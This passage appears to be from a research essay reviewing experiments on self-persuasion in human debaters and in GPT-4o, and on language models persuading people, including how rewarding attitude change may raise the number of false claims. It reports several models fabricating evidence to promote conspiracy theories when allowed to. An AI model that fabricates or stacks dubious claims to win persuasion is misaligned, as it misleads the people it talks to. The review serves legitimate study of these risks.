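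A tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy didn't remove the effect either, but this test was gentler than it sounds. Each answer earned a chance of winning a prize. If a debater reported a probability of r per cent, that chance was

1 − (R − r/100)²,

where R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Honest reports give the best chance, but small distortions cost very little. Someone who shades a report by 7 points gives up 0.07², or about half a percentage point, of the chance of winning. With the larger prize of €50, this comes to about 25 cents. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate the cost at about €2 by comparing the debaters with the competition's adjudicators, who answered the same questions, though the adjudicators may also have known more.

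Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no detectable difference to the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to about 5, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The experiment gives good reason to think that people don't drop a convenient factual belief for slightly more money, but it doesn't show what they would do if being wrong were expensive.

The effect also varied widely between topics. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average, while the gap in confidence was slightly reversed. In general, a large shift on one measure didn't predict a large shift on another. If a researcher had asked a single question about a single motion, the result would have depended heavily on the choice of question and motion.

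In *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with different statistical methods, and the main results held. This checks the original analysis, but not whether new debaters would behave the same way. They also found that between the start of the tournament and the moment before the debate, debaters assigned to support a motion moved 9.3 points towards it, while those assigned to oppose it didn't move away. The opponents moved 1.5 points towards the motion, a change that could easily be chance.

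Brunetti and colleagues take this to mean that people persuade themselves when arguing for something but not when arguing against it. The same numbers could also arise if everyone moved 5.4 points towards the motion and each side moved another 3.9 points towards its own case, leaving supporters 9.3 points closer to the motion and opponents 1.5 points closer. Schwardmann and colleagues used the adjudicators as their neutral benchmark, rather than the debaters' earlier answers, and concluded that both sides had shifted equally.

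### Motive or one-sided material

One-sided preparation could explain at least part of the debaters' shift, even if they had no motive to believe their own side. On average, they produced almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the share of arguments favouring their own side accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, 44% in confidence and 58% in donations. These percentages depend on a statistical model because the arguments were not randomly assigned, but they suggest that one-sided preparation affects overall judgements more than beliefs about particular facts.

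The experiments don't show whether the debaters were deceiving themselves. People may fail to correct for a one-sided search because they don't notice the problem or because they don't want to correct for it. Believing their assigned side may have helped debaters, since those whose beliefs happened to fit it got slightly higher scores from the adjudicators. The evidence for this was weak, however, and a benefit wouldn't prove that debaters had changed their beliefs to get it.

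Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to test whether persuaders' beliefs shift because they are motivated to persuade or because they work with one-sided material. It compares people paid to write messages that persuade others to support or oppose something with people paid only to summarise the arguments for or against it. Both groups work with one-sided material, but only the persuaders stand to gain from being convincing. If the persuaders' beliefs shift further, the motive to persuade contributes to the shift, and if both groups shift equally, one-sided material is enough to explain it. The title of Rand and Zhang's 2025 paper is their answer: *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. This is the more worrying answer for models, because their training data can be one-sided whether or not they have motives.

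Experiments on paid advice point more towards motive. In a 2017 experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed, Chen and Gesche offered some advisers a commission for recommending a particular asset. Those advisers were 17 percentage points more likely to choose the asset for themselves, which they had no reason to do if they were only pretending to like it. However, the sample was just 99 people.

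In *Bribing the self* (2020), Gneezy and colleagues ran a larger version with 900 online participants. They varied whether advisers reviewed the assets before or after learning which one carried a commission. According to Schwardmann and colleagues' review, the share of advisers who believed that the client would prefer the commissioned asset changed by 34 percentage points depending on the order. All the advisers could examine the assets and knew about the commission before they gave advice, so the order seems to have mattered. An incentive can bias a judgement more easily while someone is still forming it.

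Advisers can also exaggerate without believing what they say. Van Zant's research attributes advisers' overconfidence to strategic self-promotion rather than self-deception. This doesn't contradict Chen and Gesche, because an adviser may oversell to a client while their private views also shift a little. Confident advice is therefore poor evidence of what an adviser believes, and experimenters need a private measure of belief, preferably one that leaves advisers worse off if their beliefs are false.

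### Choosing whether to lie

A persuader who still knows what is true has to decide whether to lie. Many people turn down money to avoid lying, and economists have often attributed this to an aversion to lying itself (Gneezy, 2005; Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019). This aversion is c in the earlier toy calculation. *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) offers an additional explanation, which is that people overestimate how persuasive the truth is.

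In one experiment, 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos. In one video, the student described a real news story from the New York Times. In the other, the student saw a blank screen and had to either make up a story or admit that the screen was blank, and nearly everyone made one up. Students could earn $10 for each video that convinced a viewer. They expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but viewers believed 56% and 52%. The students' average estimate for their lies was about right, but they couldn't predict which lies would work.

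In a separate experiment, 276 students chose whether to make a true or a false video under one of four payment rules. Two of the rules paid students only if their video was believed. When true and false videos both paid $10, 6% of students chose to lie, and when a lie paid $20 and the truth paid $10, 33% did. The other two rules used the same amounts but paid students whether or not anyone believed them. Under those rules, 10% lied when both videos paid the same, and about 81% lied when a lie paid more. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that aversion to lying wasn't the main reason for honesty in this setting, since most students lied when a lie paid more and they didn't have to be persuasive.

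Part of the jump can be explained without mistaken beliefs, because lying gains the student more once payment no longer depends on the viewer. Suppose viewers believe true and false videos equally often, half the time. A lie is then worth $10 on average and a true video $5, so lying gains the student $5. When payment doesn't depend on the viewer, lying gains $10. A student who needed $7 to overcome a dislike of lying would therefore switch from honesty to lying without any mistaken beliefs about viewers. Mistaken beliefs make the contrast larger. By the students' own average predictions, a lie was worth 0.51 × 20 = $10.20 and the truth 0.67 × 10 = $6.70, a gain of only $3.50. In Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's calculations, these beliefs combined with a moderate dislike of lying and some dislike of risk fit the choices well.

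Experience could weaken this kind of honesty. The students chose only once, without knowing how viewers had responded to their true and false stories. Someone who kept making videos and saw the results might learn that the truth had little advantage. A model trained on an attitude-change reward gets this kind of feedback throughout training. Rewarding persuaders for seeming truthful might not help either. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia mention earlier evidence that people may lie even when paid to be truthful if they expect the audience to believe the lie, for example because it suits the audience's politics.

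### Time and practice

Most of these experiments ended within about an hour. The debating study lasted somewhat longer, and at the end of the online tournaments Schwardmann and colleagues asked again about the facts behind all the earlier motions. On the second day, the gap between the two sides' answers was still about 80% of its size just after the debates, even though the debaters had argued about at least one other subject since. The debaters had answered the same questions at the start, so a wish to appear consistent should have made the gap smaller. The researchers couldn't contact the debaters afterwards, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted a month.

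Practice appears to narrow the gap in debaters' factual beliefs but not the gap in their confidence in the case. The factual gap was about 10 points among debaters with less than the typical amount of experience and about 4 among the more experienced. Success at past tournaments was associated with a similar reduction. The gaps in confidence were nearly the same for both experience groups, at 5.8 and 6.2 points. The experienced debaters may have learned to keep the facts separate from the argument, or people who could already do that may have been more likely to stay in debating.

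Knowing about the bias isn't enough to remove it. The adjudicators, who were experienced debaters, predicted the average shift in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the shift in factual beliefs by about a third. The debaters whose answers they predicted belonged to the same community, but their confidence and factual beliefs still shifted.

Even a veteran debater's career is a poor match for a model's training. The researchers collected their data in the preliminary rounds, where a debater argued at most five motions, on sides that changed at random, so nothing pushed the debaters steadily towards one conclusion. They also arrived with opinions formed over years, and most would meet again at other competitions, where a reputation matters. A model in training can produce thousands of scored arguments, all for the same side if the developer wants. The human experiments can show that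 a brief assignment shifts what people believe, but not how large the shift would become if the reward continued, or whether it would level off.

Evidence on rewards that last for years has to come from people's jobs. Schwardmann and colleagues mention financial advisers who put their own money into the underperforming funds that paid them sales commissions. They also cite a study of the 2007–8 financial crisis, in which people who worked in the sales departments of mortgage providers did worse with their own property investments than colleagues in other jobs and people outside the industry. They suggest that sellers may come to believe their own pitch, but call this speculative. These people were not randomly assigned to their jobs, and someone who already expected house prices to keep rising may have been happy to sell mortgages.

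## The essay-writing experiment on people and on GPT-4o

Researchers have run a classic test of self-persuasion, called induced compliance, on both people and a language model. This allows a closer comparison than comparing debaters with a model trained in mock trials. In the test, an experimenter gets someone to argue against their own view, apparently by choice, and then asks what they think. In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 version, people did very dull tasks and then accepted either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Those who had lied for $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who had lied for $20.

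According to dissonance theory, $20 was enough reason to lie, so the better-paid liars felt less discomfort and had less need to change their view of the tasks. If this is right, a generous commission should make a salesperson less likely to believe the pitch. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuaders come to believe their case because they are paid to make it.

### Essays and choice in people

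Later experimenters mostly varied choice instead of money. They ordered some people to write an essay against their own view and reminded others that they were free to refuse. People who think they chose to write can't attribute the essay to the experimenter's orders, so the theory predicts that their attitudes will shift more. Two literature reviews estimated the average effect at d = 0.81 and d = 0.51, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in within-group standard deviations.

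In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. They based their design on a 1983 experiment about a campus alcohol ban, which had ten students in each group and an implausibly large effect of d = 2.40. In most of the new laboratories, the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees. Experimenters told one group to write arguments for the rise. They gave a second group the same task but said that taking part was completely up to them. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider.

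The reminder made students feel freer to decline. Those who heard it rated their freedom to do so at 6.5 out of 9, compared with 4.4 for those told to write the essay. But it made no difference to their attitudes. Support for the rise went up by 1.00 on a nine-point scale among students who had the choice and by 0.97 among those who didn't. The effect of choice on attitudes after the essay was d = −0.03 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The upper limit of that interval is less than a tenth of the smaller of the two earlier averages.

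Arguing for the rise shifted students' views by roughly half a point (d = 0.31) beyond the 0.47 shift in the third group, who never argued for it. Without that comparison group, the essay's effect would have seemed about twice as large as it was. Students still firmly opposed the rise after arguing for it, averaging about 2.6 out of 9.

It isn't clear that discomfort caused even this small shift. Students who argued for the rise reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the third group, but among those with a choice, the ones who felt these most strongly were the least favourable to the rise afterwards. Perhaps the strongest opponents both hated the task and didn't change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues also consider it plausible that students persuaded themselves by spending several minutes thinking up reasons on one side. This explanation would fit Rand and Zhang's conclusion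 about paid persuaders, and would require neither discomfort nor a sense of having chosen.

In *When Replication Fails*, a later commentary, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) say that they didn't disprove dissonance theory, since they tested only one of the procedures for studying it. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones had objected that students in the low-choice group, who were instructed to write their essays, still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. Those students may also have felt responsible for their essays, which would have hidden an effect of choice. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted their results as support for the theory.

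That reply depends on the earlier studies, which were weak by the commentary's own account. The 104 studies it lists averaged about 17 people per condition, and the researchers hadn't preregistered them, meaning publicly fixed their methods and analysis beforehand. A researcher needs 86 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43, which is typical for social psychology, and none of the earlier studies had that many. A choice effect may exist when people feel truly compelled, but the evidence for it is much weaker than its fame suggests.

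### The same procedure on GPT-4o

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran the procedure on GPT-4o with Vladimir Putin as the topic. The model wrote an essay supporting Putin, opposing him or on an unrelated subject. The researchers then told it they were moving to a separate task and asked for its "true perceptions", based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. It rated Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic record and vision, each on a seven-point scale. In the first study, of 150 conversations, the ratings after the pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays differed by d = 3.8.

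The second study, of 900 conversations, added the choice manipulation. In half of them the prompt demanded a particular essay. In the other half it said that the model could freely choose, but that the researchers already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. The average ratings, in standard deviations from the study's overall mean, were:

| Essay | Ordered | Nominally free to choose |
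|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated subject | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the model's ratings of Putin after essays for and against him was d = 4.2 with nominal choice and d = 3.2, about three quarters as large, without it. Choice moved the ratings nearly 0.3 further in each direction, after subtracting the slight rise it also produced following the unrelated essay. Without that subtraction, choice seems to matter much more for praise than for criticism. Lehr and colleagues also checked whether the model had written better essays when it could choose and was then swayed by them. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin, and controlling for those ratings barely changed the result.

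These values of d are far larger than any in the human experiments, but they don't show that GPT-4o's opinions are that much easier to move. Among students, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another. In the GPT-4o study, it reflects how much one model's answers vary across repeated runs of the same prompt, which is much less. After their essays, students who had argued for higher fees by choice were 0.46 of a point more favourable than the third group. With a standard deviation of about 1.8, this gives d = 0.26. If the standard deviation had been 0.11, the same difference would have given d = 4.2. The GPT-4o comparison between essays for and against also combines two shifts, whereas the human study measured one.

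The pattern doesn't fit dissonance theory well either. Unless GPT-4o had no leaning on Putin, one of the two essays matched its existing view and should have caused no dissonance, yet its ratings moved by similar amounts after both.

### Whether the model has to be the author

Text models continue the text they are given, so an essay praising Putin could lead to a favourable rating without any process like human self-persuasion. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect (the context window is all the text a model can use when it writes its next words). They accept that it may explain why the ratings moved even when the model was told which essay to write. Their case for something more humanlike depends on the ratings moving further when the model was given a choice, because they see no reason why a context window effect should depend on who chose the essay.

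Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether GPT-4o has to write the essay itself for its ratings to shift. They repeated the first study in three ways: in the ordinary chat window, through the interface that programmers use, and with the whole exchange pasted into a single block of text. Each time, GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations and the user supplied it in others. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position whoever had written it.

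This is strong evidence that the basic shift doesn't require the model to have argued for anything. Authorship may still add to the shift, since people also change their minds after reading other people's essays, and what matters is whether writing one moves them further. Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the second study, so their experiments don't test the choice effect. They argue instead that small changes in a prompt's wording often alter a model's output dramatically, and nobody infers a self from that. This is a fair point, but arbitrary sensitivity to wording gives no reason to expect that choice would strengthen the shifts for and against Putin by almost the same amount, as it did here.

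In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as a person. They had described its behaviour as mimicry and said it was no evidence of consciousness. They also present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. The key test of the claim about selfhood is whether offering the model a choice still strengthens the shift when the user supplies the essay. If it does, the effect can't depend on the model treating the essay as its own act.

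### Imitating a finding that may be false

GPT-4o showed the choice effect that 3,822 students did not. It may have learned the effect from descriptions of it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, most psychology textbooks cover cognitive dissonance theory and how researchers study it, while the large replication appeared only in 2024. A model that had learned the textbook account could continue an induced-compliance experiment to match it. In the replication, Vaidis and colleagues excluded 411 people who had worked out the purpose of the study and so might have done the same.

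Imitation of textbooks isn't the only possibility, though. Most people who volunteer to praise a politician like that politician, whereas people under orders to praise one may not. A model that had never met a word of dissonance research could learn this from ordinary writing, and would then expect a higher rating from a volunteer. This resembles the inference in self-perception theory, except that the model would be drawing it about the author of the preceding text, whoever that was. The Harmon-Joneses' objection suggests a further explanation. A blunt command in a prompt may remove the sense of choice more completely than a polite experimenter can, in which case GPT-4o could be reproducing something that people really do. (Eddie Harmon-Jones is also one of the researchers behind the GPT-4o study.)

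Højmark and colleagues' method of training copies of a model on invented documents could help separate these explanations. One copy would be trained on textbooks in which free choice strengthens attitude change, and the other on textbooks in which free choice weakens it. If the second copy then shifted less when given a choice, its behaviour would depend on how its training documents described the experiment. If both copies still shifted more when given a choice, the cause would probably be something more general than the textbook account.

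The answer affects how well human research can predict what models do. If models pick up such effects from descriptions of them, a published finding could predict a model's behaviour even when it is wrong about people, and a real human tendency that nobody had written about might not appear in the model. Agreement between a model and the psychological literature would then be poor evidence that the model and people share a mechanism.

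### Shifts in context and changes in weights

The GPT-4o experiments involved no training. Each conversation started with no record of the previous ones, and in the first study the researchers switched off ChatGPT's memory feature to ensure this. Any effect of the essay on the ratings therefore ended with the conversation. By contrast, the debaters at the online tournaments still showed most of the gap in their factual beliefs a day later.

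Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write this kind of shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅), the probability that a model gives answer y to question x in an empty conversation, to p(y | x, c), the probability after some accumulated text c. The model's weights, θ, are the same in both. Training changes θ, so the test for a lasting change in belief is whether p(y | x, ∅) differs between the old and new weights. An experiment that only varies c can't show this.

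Such experiments can show how far a model's answers drift in use. Geng and colleagues had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, and asked the models for their opinions before and after. GPT-5 shifted on 54.7% of its stated beliefs and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%. GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7% when another model tried to persuade it. Reading long texts by political and historical figures was enough to shift Grok 4 on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%.

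The debates don't look much like self-persuasion. The researchers chose questions on which the models tended to disagree, so if each model defended the answer it started with, a shift was a move towards its opponent's answer. Human debaters' views, by contrast, stayed apart after an hour of hearing the other side. A model seems to give weight to whatever arguments it is shown, including the ones it has just argued against.

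Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks to carry out and judged which opinion each action implied. Claude Sonnet 4's actions shifted in 40.0% of cases after a debate, much more often than its stated beliefs did, while GPT-5's actions shifted less than its stated beliefs. In the longer persuasion sessions, stated opinions changed early, while actions kept changing over the rounds. Asking a model for its opinion can therefore understate or overstate the drift.

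For a model trained to persuade, both kinds of change could happen at once. Suppose researchers ask a model how likely a defendant is to be guilty, with these invented results:

| | In a fresh conversation | After writing a speech for the prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% |
| After training | 52% | 75% |

Comparing the trained model after its speech with the untrained model in a fresh conversation would show a shift of 25 points. Of these, 10 come from having the speech in context, which affected the model even before training. Only 2 are a change in what the model answers when it hasn't argued for anything. The other 13 arise because training made the model more responsive to its own speech. That responsiveness would be a disposition too, since it is in the weights, but a fresh conversation would never reveal it, and a test given straight after the speech would combine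 it with the 10-point effect that existed before training.

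## Experiments with models persuading real people

Larger studies have tested how models' arguments affect people, rather than how arguing affects the arguer, which was the question in the GPT-4o experiments. Some also checked whether the arguments were true. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), used a score for attitude change to choose which replies people saw. This tests which replies such a score favours, but not how training on the score would change a model.

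The study had 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it by text with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position. Afterwards they rated the statement again. Hackenburg and colleagues measured each model's effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. About 81% of the claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. The automated accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers who rated 198 of the messages.

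### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

The researchers tried two ways of making Meta's open Llama 3.1 models more persuasive. One was best-of-k selection. As Hackenburg and colleagues describe it, they trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. Llama then wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest prediction. (A later experiment, with other models, used 20.) The other method was supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 highly persuasive dialogues from earlier in the study, which Llama learned to imitate. The effects, in percentage points, were:

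| Method | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-k selection | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 (not statistically significant) | +4.89 |

With neither method, a conversation moved opinion by 7.3 points, so selection increased the effect by almost a third.

The fall in accuracy under best-of-k selection does not show that rewarding attitude change makes a model less honest, because selection did not change Llama's weights. Only the reward model's weights changed, and that model did not generate any of the replies sent to participants. Choosing the reply predicted to be most persuasive from several candidates can lower accuracy even if the model generates those candidates just as before.

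Some simple arithmetic shows how much selection alone could do. Suppose one candidate reply in ten contains a fabrication, and the reward model always prefers a reply that has one. The participant then sees a fabrication whenever at least one of the k candidates contains it, which has probability

1 − 0.9^k.

The fabrication rate is about 72% for k = 12 and 88% for k = 20. If the developer switches the selector off, the rate immediately returns to 10%. In the earlier toy calculation, gradient training raised the model's own probability of fabricating, and that change would remain after the reward was removed. The measured fall in accuracy was far smaller than this extreme case of selection would produce, so the reward model probably had at most a weak preference for replies with inaccurate claims.

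Selection also helps less when the candidate replies are similar. When Hackenburg and colleagues applied it to models that companies had already trained extensively, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, it added only 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. They suggest that these models gave more consistent replies, so the reward model had less variety to select from. RL on belief shift is less limited by this because each update changes which replies the model is likely to write.

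Supervised fine-tuning changed Llama's weights using dialogues that the researchers had chosen for their effect on people. The models became more accurate, but the experiment detected no gain in persuasiveness. One possible reason is that some of the dialogues came from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o whose claims were comparatively accurate, and Llama may have learned that accuracy. Also, a model trained to imitate a successful conversation isn't shown which part made it succeed. The reward model was trained to predict outcomes, so its training pushed it more toward learning which parts mattered.

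This is the study's only test in which success at persuading people shaped the persuader's own weights, and it shows no sign of growing dishonesty. But it is weak evidence about whether the training instilled a disposition, because the researchers only checked what the models said when prompted to persuade. Testing for a disposition would require, for example, asking the fine-tuned model for a neutral summary of the same issue and comparing it with the original model's.

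Two versions of GPT-4o showed a much larger trade-off. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The two versions presumably have different weights, since OpenAI had trained the newer one further. But outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained it, and the comparison gives no evidence that a reward for changing attitudes caused the loss of accuracy.

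### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers also gave the models one of eight prompts, each with a different approach to persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, an instruction to provide a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

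Best-of-k selection also increased the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, this would explain only about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain, so the reward model was probably selecting for other qualities as well. Even so, the number of claims is the best single clue to what made the models persuasive.

When the prompt asked for high-quality facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under the other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. If we round the counts to 25 and 10, inaccurate claims rose from 2.2 to 9.5 per conversation, so nearly half of the 15 additional claims were inaccurate. The model may have used its best-supported points first and then added weaker ones.

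Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehood itself makes a model more persuasive by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Persuasion was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary request for facts, a difference that could be chance. The test was mild because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points. Llama may have largely ignored it, or the automated checker may have missed some fabrications. The study as a whole provides stronger evidence that falsehood itself doesn't help, because conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

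These results suggest that a reward could produce dishonest-looking output in a different way from the toy calculation, where a fabrication earned 0.5 and an honest argument 0.3. If every claim instead earned 0.3, whether true or false, a model would gain nothing by replacing a true claim with a false one, but it would gain by adding a fifteenth claim that had a one-in-two chance of being wrong. The reward would then increase the number of false claims even though they earned no more than true ones.

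A person's motive to lie usually works differently. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's students had to choose between a true story and a false one, weighing the extra pay against any dislike of lying. A model that adds claims doesn't need to make that choice. The accuracy scores also don't show whether the model recognised which of its claims were false, because the fact-checking compared them with information on the web, not with anything the model represented as true.

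Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that conversations using the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personal information about the listener would move opinion by 15.9 points. These conversations would contain 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% (about seven) would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about one) were inaccurate.

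### Paid people and prompted models

Models and people are hard to compare as persuaders because they rarely have the same incentive. In the main comparisons so far, the people earned money for persuading and the models had only a prompt. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the experiment randomly assigned the persuader to push the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker gave the answer they were pushing, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

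Quiz takers working alone got 70% of the questions right. That fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answers and to 55% when Claude did. Claude was also slightly better than humans at persuading people to choose the right answer. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers. However, the human persuaders in that comparison came from the original experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to the model or a human.

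This shows that Claude could mislead people effectively, but not that it was more willing to lie than the human persuaders were. The researchers had assigned the wrong answers, and the prompt told Claude that lying was okay because everyone had agreed to play a game. Liu and colleagues measured the quiz takers' answers and the persuaders' writing style, but not how many of the human or model persuaders' supporting claims were false.

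In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited much stronger human opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performer won £1,000, and each debater also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged about £8.50 and depended on how their results compared with the AI's. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, again had no reward, only a prompt to provide information.

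The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points further. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

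The models' lead disappeared when the researchers held them to human speed and length. Before that, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. With similar limits on both, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, to within about 1.7 points either way. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of people and models, a group's average number of claims closely predicted how persuasive it was.

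The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly three to fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Something other than the number of claims must have helped the debaters, such as a better choice of argument or a more natural exchange.

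The two studies also disagree about style. Liu and colleagues found that words expressing complete certainty, such as "definitely", accounted for part of Claude's advantage. In the 2026 experiments, the models used fewer of these words than people did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce the models' lead. Volume explains more of the lead than a confident manner does, at least for the newer models.

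Hackenburg and colleagues checked the human persuaders' claims, which Liu and colleagues did not. Some models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were far less accurate, so the results do not support a general claim that models are less truthful than people with the same goal. But even at equal accuracy, the models would make many more inaccurate claims because they make many more claims overall. If one claim in five were inaccurate for both, an AI making 37 claims in a conversation would make more than seven inaccurate ones, while a debater making three would usually make one or none.

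Listeners gave the persuaders little incentive to be accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. A reward based on these listeners' opinions would therefore contain hardly any information about truth, whether it went to a human debater or a model.

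Longer contact may change this. In the quiz experiment, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's wrong answers with each question, but didn't become clearly less likely to follow its right ones. Many questions, such as which painting Edvard Munch is famous for, were easy enough for people to catch a false answer, and those who confidently resisted a false answer trusted Claude less afterwards. A reward that adds up results over many exchanges with the same person could reflect this loss of trust, but one based on a single conversation would not.

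### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Most political positions have some true facts in their favour, so a persuader can often make a reasonable case without inventing anything. Conspiracy theories have far fewer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. The prompt explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

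Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against one. A version without the usual safeguards had similar effects. In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but raised it by only 4.6.

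GPT-4o's refusals explain a little under half of that fall. Under the accuracy instruction, it didn't try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory dropped by 14.4 points in those conversations, which implies an average rise of about 7.8 points in the others. The rest of the fall came from GPT-4o being less convincing when it did argue for the theory.

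The weaker arguments don't seem to result from fewer claims. Conversations contained about 12 substantive claims on average with the instruction and about 13 without it, counting both directions of argument. But the share of false claims in favour of the theories dropped from 22.8% to 5.9% with the instruction. False claims apparently do help a persuader when the truth offers too little support. This fits the political experiments if fabrication helps only where good evidence is scarce. However, Costello and colleagues recruited the participants for the two conditions separately, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

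GPT-4o largely avoided false claims when instructed to, which suggests that it could often tell which claims were likely to be false. If so, many of its earlier falsehoods were not honest errors. But it had permission to invent claims, so this doesn't show that the goal of persuading people would have been enough to make it lie. Even with the instruction to avoid false claims, it could still mislead people by arranging true facts to imply a false conclusion, which a check of individual claims would miss.

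Because the researchers had deliberately misled people, they followed each conversation with a second in which another model corrected the false claims. In the experiment with the unguarded version of GPT-4o, belief had risen by 13.6 points, but after the correction it was 5.8 points below where it started. Under a reward for raising belief, these conversations would have counted as successes if belief was measured before the correction and as failures if it was measured afterward. To discourage falsehood, developers using such a reward could measure belief after listeners have seen a rebuttal, although this might also reduce the measured effect of true claims.

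In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the same permission to invent evidence to four newer models. The results when the models had instructions to promote a conspiracy theory were:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
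| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

Among the three models that usually complied, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect, though the estimates are too imprecise to rank the models with confidence. All three made false claims far more often than GPT-4o had. GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of conversations, and in 62.5% it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote.

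The models had the same goal and the same permission to lie, so the differences between them must come from how their developers built and trained them. These differences make it hard to generalize about how models respond to a persuasive goal, whereas experiments on debaters can estimate an average human response. It is also unclear how much of its resistance GPT-5.2 would keep if it were trained with a reward for changing attitudes. It still tried to promote the theory in about one conversation in five, and if those attempts raised belief, training would have many successes to reinforce.

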